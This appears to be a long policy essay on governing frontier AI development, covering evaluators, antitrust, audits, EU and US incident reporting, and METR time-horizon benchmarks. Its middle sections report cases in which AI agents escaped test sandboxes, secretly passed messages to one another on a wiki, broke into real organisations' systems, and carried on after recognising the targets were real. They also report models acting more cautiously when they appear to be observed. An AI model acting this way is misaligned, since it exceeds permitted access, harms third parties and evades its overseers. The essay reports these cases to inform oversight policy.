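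Governments could set standards and license evaluators, as Amodei now suggests. In September, California passed laws that create standards for independent verification organisations and a registry of evaluators. A rule about redaction is harder to write. Publishing every detail of a dangerous capability would help attackers, so someone has to decide what to leave out. A government office with security clearance could review disputed redactions, which would be better than letting the company make the final decision.

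Karpf's main objection in *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026) is that embedded evaluators lack power. Amodei compares them to the supervisors who work inside banks, but Karpf points out that bank supervisors have an effect because the government can impose serious penalties. If METR publishes a critical report, Anthropic can carry on anyway. Amodei's proposed law would address this by letting testers block a release or a training run. Until Congress passes something like it, the evaluators can verify that a company has slowed down but can't force it to.

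### Access is not evidence

The title of Brookings' *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026) states another objection. An evaluator with full access may still be unable to say whether a model is dangerous. Chiodo makes a similar point about documents. He says that an auditor with a million documents gets as little done as an auditor with none, and that auditors mostly need access to people.

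Access helps most with questions of fact about the company, such as whether it ran the tests it promised and whether anyone overruled the results. An insider can settle these by reading records and asking employees. Whether a model could help engineer a pathogen is a scientific question, and access to the model's developers doesn't provide a good test if none exists.

Models may also behave differently when someone is checking them. In an experiment Krywko describes, the nonprofit AI lab Transluce gave models the same tasks but changed who they appeared to be talking to. The effects were small on average, but models answered more cautiously when the user appeared to work at an AI lab.

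The best reply is that evaluators can ask the developer to prove a specific claim. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) proposes that evaluators try to verify or falsify the developer's own safety claims. For example, an evaluator with enough access can check the claim "Our monitors cover every internal use of this model." If the evidence is too weak to support the claim, development could wait until the developer produces better evidence.

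### Rivals and open weights

A company that waits alone may fall behind. Constantin quotes Amodei saying that US frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart, so a six-week delay is a substantial sacrifice. The day before Amodei's announcement, Google DeepMind had credited self-improvement for progress in its latest model. A unilateral delay could even make things worse if a less careful company takes the lead.

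Amodei answers that responsible practices spread because companies compete for staff and customers who care about them. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, is sceptical because Anthropic also encourages others to race by racing itself. A law would restrain American rivals more reliably than another company's example does. To deal with Chinese rivals, Amodei relies on export controls on advanced chips, and he thinks the US has enough of a lead to take reasonable precautions. But Parekh reports that Amodei estimates this lead is rarely more than six to twelve months, and a few long delays could use it up.

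Open-weight developers, who publish their models' weights for anyone to download, are harder to deal with. Amodei's law would apply only to companies at or near the frontier. Suppose the leading company holds back a model with a dangerous ability, and a year later a smaller developer publishes one that can do the same. By then the smaller developer's model may be too far behind the frontier for the law to cover, though it is just as dangerous. A threshold based on the ability would avoid this, at least for developers within the country's reach. For developers beyond it, holding back the frontier mainly gives defenders time to prepare.

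### The antitrust dispute

Competitors who agree to slow down may also break US antitrust law, which lets each company decide alone to release fewer products but generally forbids rivals from agreeing to do so. Anthropic's own delay therefore carries much less legal risk than the industry-wide limits in Amodei's second step.

Six days after his September essay, a group of chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI. They allege that the company leaders' public support for slowing AI amounted to an illegal agreement among competitors (Associated Press, 2026, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown*). To win, they will need to show that the companies made an agreement. Several executives praising the same essay is weak evidence of one, though private messages could provide stronger evidence.

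Amodei had asked the government for a narrow antitrust waiver for safety talks, while Altman said safety work didn't need to wait for one. In *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, Hanley and Rao (2026) call the request for an exemption a ruse. Most antitrust experts the US Chamber of Commerce consulted in November also opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators.

A statute would avoid most of the difficulty. If Congress required every frontier developer to wait 60 days, the companies would not need an agreement with one another. They could still share test methods and incident reports, which carries less legal risk because it doesn't restrict anyone's output.

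### Can a yearly audit serve as a gate?

Illinois will be the first state to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers. The audits will start in 2028 under SB 315, which the governor signed in July 2026, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026).

Yearly audits can fall behind a developer's releases. Suppose auditors visit every January and the developer releases new models in February, June and October. The auditors examine the February model 11 months after its release, when two newer models have already replaced it. Only the October model is still the company's latest when it is audited.

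GovAI's *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* recommends continuous assessment, with detailed public reports at least every quarter and a clear way to escalate serious concerns. Quarterly reports would cut the longest wait in the example from 11 months to about three, but they could still come after a release. To stop a dangerous model, someone has to check it before the developer takes the next step, whenever that is. Amodei's proposal to assess risks at the start of each training run or internal deployment has the right timing.

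An annual audit could still make such a gate more trustworthy. Auditors could pick several of the year's releases and check whether the developer ran the required tests before release, who saw the results and whether anyone changed a threshold to let a model through. Expecting these checks gives a company a reason to behave properly throughout the year. But if the auditors find that it skipped a test before publishing a model's weights, they can only report it, because other people already have copies.

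## The case for open-ended duties to look for risks that no rule names

A developer can run every required test on time and still miss a danger that none of them covers. Some people therefore want the law to require a search for serious risks and leave the choice of tests to the developer. Drug makers already have a duty like this. They must track side effects after a medicine goes on sale, including ones nobody thought of during the trials.

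The main argument for an open-ended duty is that some failures only appear in use. *Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage* (Sheahan, 2026), a post on OpenAI's alignment blog, says that developers can learn only so much before release, and that "unknown unknowns" arise once a model is exposed to the full range of real use. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes how the company allowed limited internal use of a model trained for long tasks and saw new kinds of failure that its pre-release evaluations had missed. OpenAI paused access and used the failures to build new evaluations. A law that required only the existing evaluations would have given OpenAI no reason to keep looking for new failures.

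### What Europe asks developers to look for

Developers who sign the EU's Code of Practice already have an open-ended duty to look for risks beyond the four it names. They must use state-of-the-art methods, so the duty becomes more demanding as methods improve. Soares (2026) adds in *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough* that signatories have agreed to reassess risks after a serious incident and to introduce new safeguards when a risk is no longer acceptable. In its first requests for information, the European Commission asked developers how they monitor their models after release.

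Suppose hundreds of hospitals let the same model order their supplies, and it makes the same mistake at all of them, so that a common drug runs short across a country. A developer that tested only for weapons, cyberattacks, manipulation and loss of control would miss this risk. Under the wider duty, the developer should ask before release what could go wrong if many hospitals relied on one model, watch for complaints afterwards, and reassess the risk when the first shortages appear.

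The AI Act also has a reporting duty that doesn't depend on any list of capabilities. Article 55, as quoted in act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, requires providers to "keep track of, document and report, without undue delay" what they know about serious incidents and possible ways to correct them. The Commission says reporting an incident is not an admission of wrongdoing, which gives companies one less reason to stay silent.

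### The incidents of summer 2026

Between July and September 2026, four of the largest developers disclosed that their models had reached the systems of real organisations during testing.

| Developer | Systems reached | When it happened | When the public learned of the developer's part |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Hugging Face | July | 21 July |
| Anthropic | Three organisations | From April | 30 July |
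| Meta | One outside service | By early August | 6 August |
| OpenAI | RubyGems, a software registry | May | September |
| Google | Three companies | May | 18 September |

The break-in at Hugging Face was the most serious of OpenAI's known incidents. In *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), OpenAI calls it a "warning shot" and reports that copies of its models that were supposed to work separately found a way to communicate, got onto the internet without permission and broke into other companies' systems. Most were looking for answers to their test. Some recognised that this was probably unauthorised and carried on, while others refused to take part.

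Anthropic's models had an easier route to the internet. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that Anthropic had told the models they were in a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open. The models then attacked real organisations, mostly believing that these were part of the exercise. Anthropic considers this closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure.

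ABC News' *Meta says its AI model hacked another company* (2026) reports that Meta also blamed a misconfiguration. Sabin's *Google is the latest AI lab with a security testing mishap* (2026) reports that Google's model stopped once it detected that it had reached real companies. The testing lab Irregular ran the evaluations in the Anthropic, Meta and Google cases, and says the same security issues led to all three. The three disclosures are therefore weak evidence that three developers independently made the same mistake.

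In August the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, also announced that agents in its own cyber tests had carried out potentially harmful activity against real people and organisations. The institute had deliberately given the agents internet access and turned off some safeguards to measure the models' full ability. It contained the incident within about an hour of discovering it.

### Which named risks covered the incidents

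The Code had already listed most of what went wrong. The four main risks it names include cyberattacks and loss of control, and its longer list includes evading human oversight and colluding with other AI systems, both of which OpenAI's agents arguably did. There had also been warnings. In April, Anthropic said that an early model had escaped an isolated test environment when told to try, and in May, OpenAI described an internal model that got around its restrictions to post results on a public site (Fortune, 2026).

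The incidents therefore give only limited support for open-ended duties. The Code's list would have been enough to alert a developer that took it seriously at every stage of its work. But evaluators overlooked where the harm could happen. They mostly imagined a criminal using the model to cause harm after release, and a test environment full of fictional companies seemed safe. Anthropic now says that it needs to change how it thinks about such environments. A duty to ask what could go wrong anywhere in a model's development might have prompted that realization sooner than a list of capabilities did.

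### Whether the duties applied before release

The Commission told Soares that the Act's duties cover loss of control and apply to a model "from the start of its large pre-training run until its retirement". On that reading, the duty to assess and reduce systemic risk applied to a model like OpenAI's long before anyone planned to sell it.

Others read the law more narrowly. The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki* states that the duties in Article 55 begin once a developer places a model on the market. OpenAI says an unreleased internal research model was chiefly responsible for the break-in. Constantin (2026), in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*, reports that lawyers think the Act's exemption for research places testing entirely outside the Act.

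Gianmarco Gori, a legal researcher at the Vrije Universiteit Brussel, told Soares that experts have no clear consensus on models still in testing. He describes the Act as product legislation, built around concepts such as placing a product on the market, so it fits poorly when a model has affected someone's systems without formally entering the market. Brando Benifei, who led the European Parliament's negotiations on the Act, thinks the AI Office has the powers it needs and mainly lacks resources and political backing. But the strongest power he mentions is to restrict or recall dangerous models "placed on the EU market", and a recall has no effect on a model that only the company has.

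Harshvardhan Pandit of Trinity College Dublin sees a practical problem even with released models, because a provider can say it has fixed the fault or switched to another model. He wants regulators to spell out which precautions they could demand, such as cutting off a model's internet access until the developer has fixed the fault.

Bastians and Herbosch (2026) conclude in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* that the Hugging Face break-in was reportable but that future incidents may not be. OpenAI did report the break-in. The market argument may be weaker in this case because GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI doesn't describe as internal-only, played a smaller part in it.

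The AI Office may soon have to take a position. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reports that the EU is investigating OpenAI and Anthropic. Both companies volunteered documents, but the Office found these insufficient and sent formal requests. One of its questions is whether models run in environments they can't break out of.

If the narrow reading is right, the law would leave a bad gap because it would apply only from release. Before release, developers know least about what a model can do, and they often test it with its safeguards off to find out.

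### Deadlines for reporting incidents

*Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) found that in July 2025 only China and the EU required companies to report incidents involving general-purpose AI. California has since begun to require this too, and New York will from 1 January 2027.

| Rule | Event | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Serious incident | Without undue delay |
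| EU Code of Practice | Cybersecurity breach | 5 days |
| EU Code of Practice | Serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment | 15 days |
| California's SB 53 | Critical safety incident | 15 days |
| New York's RAISE Act | Critical safety incident | 72 hours |

New York's deadline is 12 days shorter than California's. That could matter a lot if a model is still uncontained, but OpenAI's timeline suggests that when the countdown starts matters even more. Agents first reached the internet without permission on 26 May, and an internal team noticed such behaviour in late May. The people who dealt with a related security problem in early July didn't know how significant it was, and OpenAI didn't link its agents to Hugging Face until 20 July.

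If both states' deadlines had applied and the clock had started on 26 May, reports would have been due on 29 May in New York and 10 June in California, both about a month or more before the break-in. If the clock had started 55 days later, on 20 July, the reports would have been due on 23 July and 4 August, after the damage.

The sighting in May probably would not have counted as an incident, since nobody had shown any harm. The Next Web identifies the same gap in the EU Code, which sets no obvious deadline for a model that misbehaves without hurting anyone. Its example is a German-language wiki that OpenAI's agents used for about two months to pass messages to one another. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026) reports roughly 17,000 posts on the site, which had been edited about 20 times in the previous decade.

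Companies can also disagree with regulators about how serious an incident has to be before it must be reported. In Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité*, a Commission spokesperson confirms that OpenAI filed no formal report about RubyGems. The registry had suspended new registrations for four days in May and removed more than 500 malicious files, according to The Brussels Times' *OpenAI confirms autonomous AI breaches* (2026). OpenAI says its agents used the site only to reach the internet for harmless tasks. The Next Web reports that the Commission confirmed receiving a report about the wiki, but Euractiv says OpenAI did not report it.

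The Commission wants companies to say precisely how they will fix a problem, but a three-day deadline rarely leaves enough time to find out what happened, let alone test a fix. OpenAI took more than a month to publish its full account. Regulators could ask for a brief notice within days and a complete report later, and could require the notice even if nobody has been harmed yet.

### Enforcing a duty to search

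Like Marino and Lane's automated Inspector, a regulator could confirm that a developer had searched for risks but not that it had searched well. If the search found nothing, the paperwork would look the same whether the model was safe or the searchers were careless.

Punishing developers for the risks they find would discourage them from looking, since a company that looks less would face fewer penalties. Judging them in hindsight isn't much fairer, because once a model has broken into Hugging Face, it seems obvious that someone should have been watching for it.

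A more practical rule would specify where developers have to look and leave open what they might find. Before the incident, OpenAI used software to monitor its models' written reasoning during many training runs and most internal coding work, but not during the evaluations that went wrong. It now requires this monitoring whenever a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol uses tools in training or evaluation. An automated compliance tool could easily check that by calculating the share of these runs that had a working monitor. It could also check how quickly staff respond to alerts. OpenAI now expects staff to pause any activity that triggers one of the most severe alerts unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alert is false.

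A rule like this would make it possible to automate part of the duty. Taylor makes a related proposal that public evaluations should report how much about a system remains unmeasured. But 100% coverage only shows that a monitor was running, and the monitor may not recognise a kind of trouble its designers never considered. OpenAI believes that its current monitoring would have raised the alarm more than a day before the models breached Hugging Face. That estimate may be too optimistic, because the company tuned its monitor for this sort of behaviour during its investigation.

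### Finding what nobody is looking for

Anthropic's review gives an idea of how hard an undirected search can be. The company went through 141,006 evaluation runs in which a model could have reached the internet, and found six that led to a break-in, or about one in 23,500. Suppose that reviewers had instead picked runs at random, with no particular suspicion. If they read a fraction f of the runs, their chance of seeing at least one of the six would be

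1 − (1 − f)^6

Reading 1,000 runs would give them only about a 4% chance of seeing the problem. For a 95% chance, they would have to read about 55,000, and they would still have to recognise it.

A language model can read 55,000 transcripts, so volume isn't the main obstacle. These were hacking tests, so a monitor told to report hacking would have flagged nearly every run. To pick out the six, it would have had to check whether the target was real, which seemed unnecessary as long as everyone believed the environment was sealed. The two affected organisations that Anthropic reached hadn't noticed anything either.

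Anthropic found its own incidents quickly once it had a reason to look. OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face incident on 21 July. Anthropic began its review on 23 July and had identified all three of its incidents by the next day, although the earliest dated from April. It told Irregular on 27 July, and Irregular says it notified all the relevant labs by the end of the month.

This is the best argument for making companies report incidents to one another as well as to a regulator. One company's report gives the others something specific to search for in both old and new records. A regulator that received the first report could send every developer the same question within a day. In 2026 the information spread because OpenAI chose to publish and Anthropic chose to check. The public learned about Google's incidents seven weeks after the notifications.

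Outsiders can also find what a developer has missed or kept quiet about. Independent researchers uncovered the wiki and revealed OpenAI's part in the RubyGems episode. According to The Next Web, OpenAI's leadership had known about the wiki for weeks before commenting publicly. A reporting system that accepts evidence from researchers, employees and affected companies would depend less on the developer noticing problems and disclosing them.

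### How an incident becomes a test

An open-ended search can eventually produce an ordinary test suite, which is the main reply to the complaint that such duties are too vague. In one well-documented case, the Hugging Face incident led OpenAI to build an evaluation that measures how readily a model compromises the infrastructure around it while taking ExploitGym, the hacking test its agents had been trying to solve. Other versions of a model can now take the same evaluation, and an automated tool could run it.

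The evaluation existed by 26 August, when OpenAI described it. The company had connected its models to the break-in on 20 July, so the work took at most about five weeks. An agent had first reached the internet without permission on 26 May, between 8 and 13 weeks before the evaluation was ready. The evaluation lag may be longer, since models could have had the ability before any of them used it.

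OpenAI's first results showed that a model's tendency to compromise infrastructure could fall more than 100-fold when the model ran with the instructions and surrounding software of the public ChatGPT. This is reassuring about the product, but it means a test of the product would have revealed very little about the danger inside the laboratory.

The investigation also found that agents unable to succeed legitimately kept going and took bigger risks, a pattern few people would have thought to put in a rule. Before the incident, no OpenAI model had ever solved 198 of ExploitGym's 898 tasks, and those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed with one another during the break-in. Evaluators now have a good reason to include impossible tasks in their suites and to score whether a model stops and reports that it is stuck.

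However, this method produces tests only after something has gone wrong, so it doesn't suit irreversible harms such as the release of a pathogen. OpenAI also warns that future incidents may not resemble this one, so a test suite based on it could give false comfort.

### Monitoring after release

Once a model is in public use, developers have far more behaviour to examine than any test can produce. Sheahan proposes that reasoning models review how users respond, because a complaint or correction often shows that something went wrong even when nobody had defined the fault in advance. The reviewing model then tries to identify the fault. This automates part of an open-ended duty, since nobody has to write a separate test for each kind of failure.

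Relying on complaints should work best for failures that annoy people. A user who wanted help with a crime and got it has no reason to complain, and agents working alone for days may have no user to object. Nobody was using the old German wiki, so OpenAI was unlikely to get a complaint from there.

Jacob Steinhardt, who leads the research nonprofit Transluce, told Krywko that sampling a model's real interactions "doesn't let you anticipate new problems before they happen". He is right that a sample contains only what has already occurred, but it can still reveal a problem while it is small, as when an agent first leaves a note for another and does no harm. How useful that is depends on how quickly the problem grows. At OpenAI it took about two months, which would have been enough time to act if anyone had passed the warning on.

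### When models can tell who is watching

Monitoring depends on developers being able to see what a model does and roughly why. In Transluce's August 2026 experiment, models were more cautious with users who appeared to work at an AI lab, and reasoned longer and more critically. The differences were small on average, so they hardly invalidate existing test results. Steinhardt is more worried that newer models no longer write in their reasoning that they have recognised the person, as older ones sometimes did. He says the field doesn't really know how to solve this.

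Cambridge mathematician Maurice Chiodo suggests sampling a model's behavior when it does not detect that it is being observed. This helps only if evaluators can tell when that is the case, and they are losing some of the evidence they need for this. The UK AI Security Institute has reported that frontier models are becoming harder to monitor.

In Anthropic's incidents, models made the opposite mistake and took the real world for a test. Mythos 5 reasoned that its plan would be unacceptable on the real internet, then persuaded itself that it was in a simulation and went ahead. An older model, Opus 4.7, recognised that its target was real and continued anyway. The newest of the three stopped. Anthropic could distinguish these three break-ins because the models had written down their reasoning. Each case calls for a different fix, and without that reasoning the company would have known much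 less about what to change.

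## Whether tests can be replaced as fast as models outgrow them

OpenAI took about five weeks to turn the Hugging Face break-in into a working evaluation, but it already knew which behaviour to look for. Evaluators often need much longer, and models keep improving in the meantime. The dispute over timing therefore depends partly on how fast models outgrow a test suite and how fast people can add harder tests.

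Headroom is how far a test suite's hardest tasks exceed what current models can do. When it runs out, the suite is saturated, meaning models score so high that evaluators can no longer tell them apart or estimate the upper limit of their ability.

### Measuring models in hours of human work

METR's time horizon is useful here because it puts tasks and models on the same scale, hours of skilled human work. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the method. METR pays professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity to attempt its tasks, and takes the geometric mean of the successful times. If one person needs two hours and another needs eight, the task counts as four hours long. A model then attempts every task six times, and METR fits a curve to the results. The curve has the form

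chance of success = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b)

where t is the length of the task, h is the model's time horizon, and b sets how quickly success falls off as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the chance is one half. If b were 1, the model would succeed 80% of the time on tasks a quarter as long as its horizon, and 20% of the time on tasks four times as long.

A time horizon measures how long tasks take people, not how long a model spends on them, and models usually finish several times faster. It also doesn't show how widely a model's success varies between tasks of similar length. GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

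In March 2025, METR found that the best models' time horizons had doubled about every seven months since 2019. *Time Horizon 1.1*, from January 2026, put the doubling time since 2023 at 131 days, or a little over four months (confidence interval 107 to 161 days). METR's older task suite gave 165 days for the same period, so some of the apparent acceleration came from the change of tasks.

Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) give the newest figures in METR's November report, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. They put the doubling time at about 3.6 months and found that public models now reach up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers. In *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, Faisal (2026) describes the best models' reach as about a working week, though 27 hours is closer to three and a half working days.

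### How far to trust the figures

The 27-hour figure is uncertain because, as Faisal notes, METR mostly estimated how long people would need for the new tasks. But errors in these estimates need not affect the doubling time. If people could do every task in half the time METR assumed, every model's horizon would halve and the doubling time would stay the same.

*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed METR's data to allow for uncertainty in how long the tasks take humans. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, but the horizons themselves changed more. A systematic error as large as the usual difference between people would multiply or divide the horizons by 2.3, and accounting for people who failed a task would raise them by 28% to 47%. The doubling time could still be biased if METR gave its hardest tasks to its strongest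 people, because the recorded times would then understate how hard those tasks are. ErnestScribbler could not test this without more data from METR.

The newest models are also the hardest to measure. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) explains that, as the older suite saturated, the results became more sensitive to choices in the analysis. Fixing one statistical mistake lowered recent models' time horizons by up to 20% but changed earlier ones less. Correcting for noise in the human times might lower the best models' horizons by about 30%, though METR could not rule out anything from 0% to 60%. At the current rate, a 30% cut equals less than two months of progress.

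The scale isn't perfectly even either. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, compared 26 models on 228 tasks and found that a task that takes people 30 minutes is barely harder for AI than one that takes two minutes. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. Above 30 minutes, each doubling in length adds a fairly steady amount of difficulty, so counting in doublings makes sense for today's models. Few of the tasks were long enough to check whether this pattern continues beyond a day or two of work.

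### What saturation does and does not prove

When METR measured Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026, it estimated a time horizon of about 12 hours. Cotra (2026), who works at METR, reports in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that the 95% confidence interval was 5.3 to 66 hours, and explains that it was so wide because the benchmark was nearly saturated. The top of the range is more than 12 times the bottom, which is about 13 months of progress if horizons double every 3.6 months. A developer would not learn much about whether its model was dangerous from such an imprecise measurement.

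Adding more easy tasks would not have helped. The forum post *You're gonna need a bigger boat (benchmark), METR* points out that Opus 4.6 solved 98% of the 82 tasks that take people less than four minutes, so those tasks provided almost no information about the model. The post calls for tasks that take people between 16 hours and five days.

Models are also outgrowing general benchmarks. When Phan and colleagues (2025) published *Humanity's Last Exam*, the best model scored 8% on the full set. In November 2026, Anthropic reported a score of 74.2% for Claude Fable 5.2 in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*. Claude Fable 5.2 was allowed to use tools, which may account for part of the increase.

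ARC-AGI-3, a reasoning test, lasted a much shorter time. The ARC Prize Foundation launched it in March 2026, when the best models scored under 1%. In November, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3% on the standard setup and 100% on one adapted for OpenAI's models, according to results quoted in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (Mowshowitz, 2026). So the model saturated the test within eight months, but only on the adapted setup. For a dangerous-capability evaluation, that setup would be more relevant, because a determined attacker would also adapt the software around the model.

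Hacking tests are losing headroom too. By the time of the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI's models had solved all but 198 of ExploitGym's tasks at least once. Any of those 198 may be broken or impossible, so evaluators can count a task as headroom only if someone has shown that it has a solution.

Saturation does not prove that a model is dangerous. A model could answer every question on an academic exam and still be unable to get into a water plant's control network. People could solve every environment in ARC-AGI-3 when it launched, so a perfect score there shows only that a model can do what people already could. When a dangerous-capability evaluation saturates, evaluators lose their grounds for saying the model is safe, but they still have to find out what it can do in realistic conditions.

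Time horizons on real work also seem to be much shorter than METR's. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) uses data that OpenAI and Google published about their internal AI use. According to Faisal's summary, models succeeded 80% of the time on tasks of about 16 minutes at OpenAI and nine minutes at Google. Naam says that estimates extrapolated from METR's chart were 33 and 41 times longer, and that OpenAI's figure grew much more slowly from June to October than those extrapolations predict.

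This suggests that models can saturate a suite of tidy, checkable tasks long before they can do the corresponding work in a company. That is less reassuring for hacking, where success is often easy to check because the attacker either gets in or doesn't. Evaluators also don't get more time to replace the tidy tasks, since models outgrow those at the faster rate.

### The arithmetic of headroom

Suppose the horizon doubles every d months. While evaluators spend B months building a suite, the horizon grows by a factor of

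2^(B/d)

If the hardest tasks are k times as long as the current horizon, the headroom lasts

d × log2(k)

The table compares the current doubling time with the seven months that METR first reported.

| | Doubling every 7 months | Doubling every 3.6 months |
|---|---|---|
| Growth in six months | 1.8 times | 3.2 times |
| Growth in a year | 3.3 times | 10 times |
| How long twofold headroom lasts | 7 months | 3.6 months |
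| How long fourfold headroom lasts | 14 months | 7 months |
| How long tenfold headroom lasts | 23 months | 12 months |
| How long hundredfold headroom lasts | 47 months | 24 months |

If the doubling time is wrong by 10% in either direction, annual growth is between about 8 and 13 times. The doubling time could also change. *METR Time Horizons*, a forum post about METR's January update, already put growth at about tenfold a year, up from about threefold before 2024. It predicted that growth would slow in 2026 or 2027, as developers become less able to increase the share of computing power they spend on reinforcement learning. METR's November figure does not show a slowdown yet.

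A regulator might publish a new test suite every January, with tasks up to four times as long as the current horizon. When the horizon doubled every seven months, such a suite would have lasted 14 months, so the next one would have arrived in time. With a doubling time of 3.6 months, the suite would be saturated by early August, and for almost five months of every year the regulator would have no test that could put an upper bound on what the best models might do.

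To avoid that gap, evaluators have to plan further ahead. A suite that takes six months to build and must then last a year has to allow for 18 months of progress. If the horizon doubles every 3.6 months, that is five doublings, or a 32-fold increase. Starting from a 27-hour horizon, the hardest tasks would have to take a skilled person 864 hours, about five months of full-time work. At the older rate, a sixfold increase would have been enough, and the hardest tasks would take about four weeks.

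More frequent updates help a great deal. If the regulator added new tasks every three months, and each batch still took six months to build, evaluators would only have to plan for nine months of progress. The hardest tasks would have to be about 5.7 times as long as the current horizon, or 153 hours, which is again about four weeks of work. The regulator would need two teams working in parallel, each releasing a batch every six months. The regulator can therefore update the test often even if tasks are slow to build, but the longer they take to build, the further ahead evaluators have to predict how difficult they should be.

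These numbers are for software work. METR found similar exponential trends in other fields but very different horizons, and expects horizons across all economically valuable tasks to vary by several orders of magnitude. Evaluators who test for biological or persuasive abilities could use the same formulas, but they would first need to measure models' current horizons in their own field.

### How long a hard suite takes to build

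METR's own suite provides the best record of how fast evaluators can keep up.

| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| March 2025 | METR publishes its first horizons, using 170 tasks, 14 of which take people at least eight hours. The best model's horizon is about an hour. |
| January 2026 | METR expands the suite to 228 tasks, 31 of them at least eight hours long. |
| May 2026 | METR warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable. |
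| June 2026 | METR cannot find an upper limit for Claude Mythos 5. |
| November 2026 | METR reports results on new, harder tasks. |

The January update took about ten months and slightly more than doubled the number of long tasks. In roughly the same period, the longest time horizon rose more than fivefold, from 60 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet to 320 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5. The larger suite made measurements more precise, lowering the upper end of the confidence interval for Opus 4.5 from 4.4 times the estimate to 2.3 times. But METR acknowledged at the time that the latest models failed relatively few of the tasks.

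More than six months passed between the May warning and the November report. If the best models' horizon doubled every 3.6 months, it would have grown by a factor of about 3.5. One of the most widely used measures of software skill was saturated, so it could not have shown whether models had crossed a dangerous threshold. The evaluation lag for any particular danger could still have been negative.

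*You're gonna need a bigger boat* argues that METR has enough money to add long tasks and asks why it hasn't. Quality control is probably part of the reason. When METR revised its suite in January, it removed 15 of the original 170 tasks and changed the definitions of 40 more, nearly a third in total. The typical problems were confusing instructions, scoring errors, and tasks that a model could "reward-hack", which means scoring well without doing what the designers intended. Designers have many more chances to make such mistakes in a week-long task than in a ten-minute one.

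The human baseline is another obstacle. METR had timed people on only 5 of the 31 longest tasks and relied on estimates for the rest. If it wanted three people to finish each of 30 40-hour tasks, it would need 3,600 hours of skilled work. At a hypothetical rate of $100 an hour, that would cost $360,000, not counting pay for failed attempts. A frontier developer could easily afford this, but a nonprofit might have to choose between it and other work.

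With the 864-hour tasks that an annual renewal would require, the same baseline would cost about $7.8 million. It would take at least five months, because each task would take one person that long, however many people were hired. In that time the horizon would have grown to about 2.6 times its original length. If the current trend continued, by about March 2028 a task at the best models' horizon would take a person 3.6 months, as long as the horizon takes to double. Timing people on the hardest tasks would no longer be practical, and evaluators would have to use estimates or compare models with one another.

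Some tasks have no maximum score, so a stronger model can always score higher. For example, an evaluator might ask a model to make a program run as fast as possible, or to defend a network against another model for as long as it can. But someone still has to decide which score is dangerous, and that usually means finding out what skilled people can achieve and how much harm that level of skill would allow.

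### How long evaluators get with a model

Running a finished suite is much quicker than building one. METR's roughly 1,000 runs could in theory take about a day, but METR says an evaluation takes at least one to two weeks in practice. Staff have to set up access, choose the software that lets the model use tools, and try it on a small set of practice tasks. They often have to restart runs because the infrastructure breaks or a task needs fixing. Language models and keyword searches then help flag suspicious successes for several people to review.

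Two weeks is a short delay at the current rate of progress, since the horizon grows by only about 9% in that time, but the queue can be a problem. After an update on 8 May 2026, METR's results page still had no horizons for Claude Opus 4.7, Grok 4.3 or GPT-5.5, and METR says it can't promise to cover every notable release because its capacity is limited.

The 30-day window in the US government's voluntary framework should be enough to run an existing test suite, and perhaps to repeat the most worrying parts with better prompts and tools. Building a hard new suite in that time is unrealistic. Evaluators who first see a model at the start of the window therefore depend on tests they designed for weaker models.

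In the evaluation of Claude Mythos 5, those tests were not hard enough. METR (2026) described the work as preliminary in a summary published on 9 June. It had chosen a minimal set of tasks to find an upper limit on the model's ability quickly, and ran the model on 38 of its hardest software tasks, some of them about research and development. Mythos 5 generally did better than an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, and solved some tasks that no public model evaluated by METR had solved.

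Passing a task shows that a model can do at least that much. To set an upper limit on its abilities, evaluators need tasks that it fails even when given a fair chance. METR concluded that its tasks could not set such a limit for Mythos 5, and that it would have to develop additional hard, production-ready tasks to do so.

METR still considered Mythos 5 probably unable to "fully and reliably automate R&D" for frontier projects that last several weeks. It had seen the model sometimes misunderstand subtle instructions and, on an open-ended research task, choose poor measures of success and focus on the wrong information. The results also fitted a roughly steady trend, and Anthropic had supplied a little extra evidence for this reading. The judgement is reasonable, but it depends on trends and on the developer's information in a way that one based on a clear failure on a well-designed test would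 not. METR wanted more time, evaluations and information.

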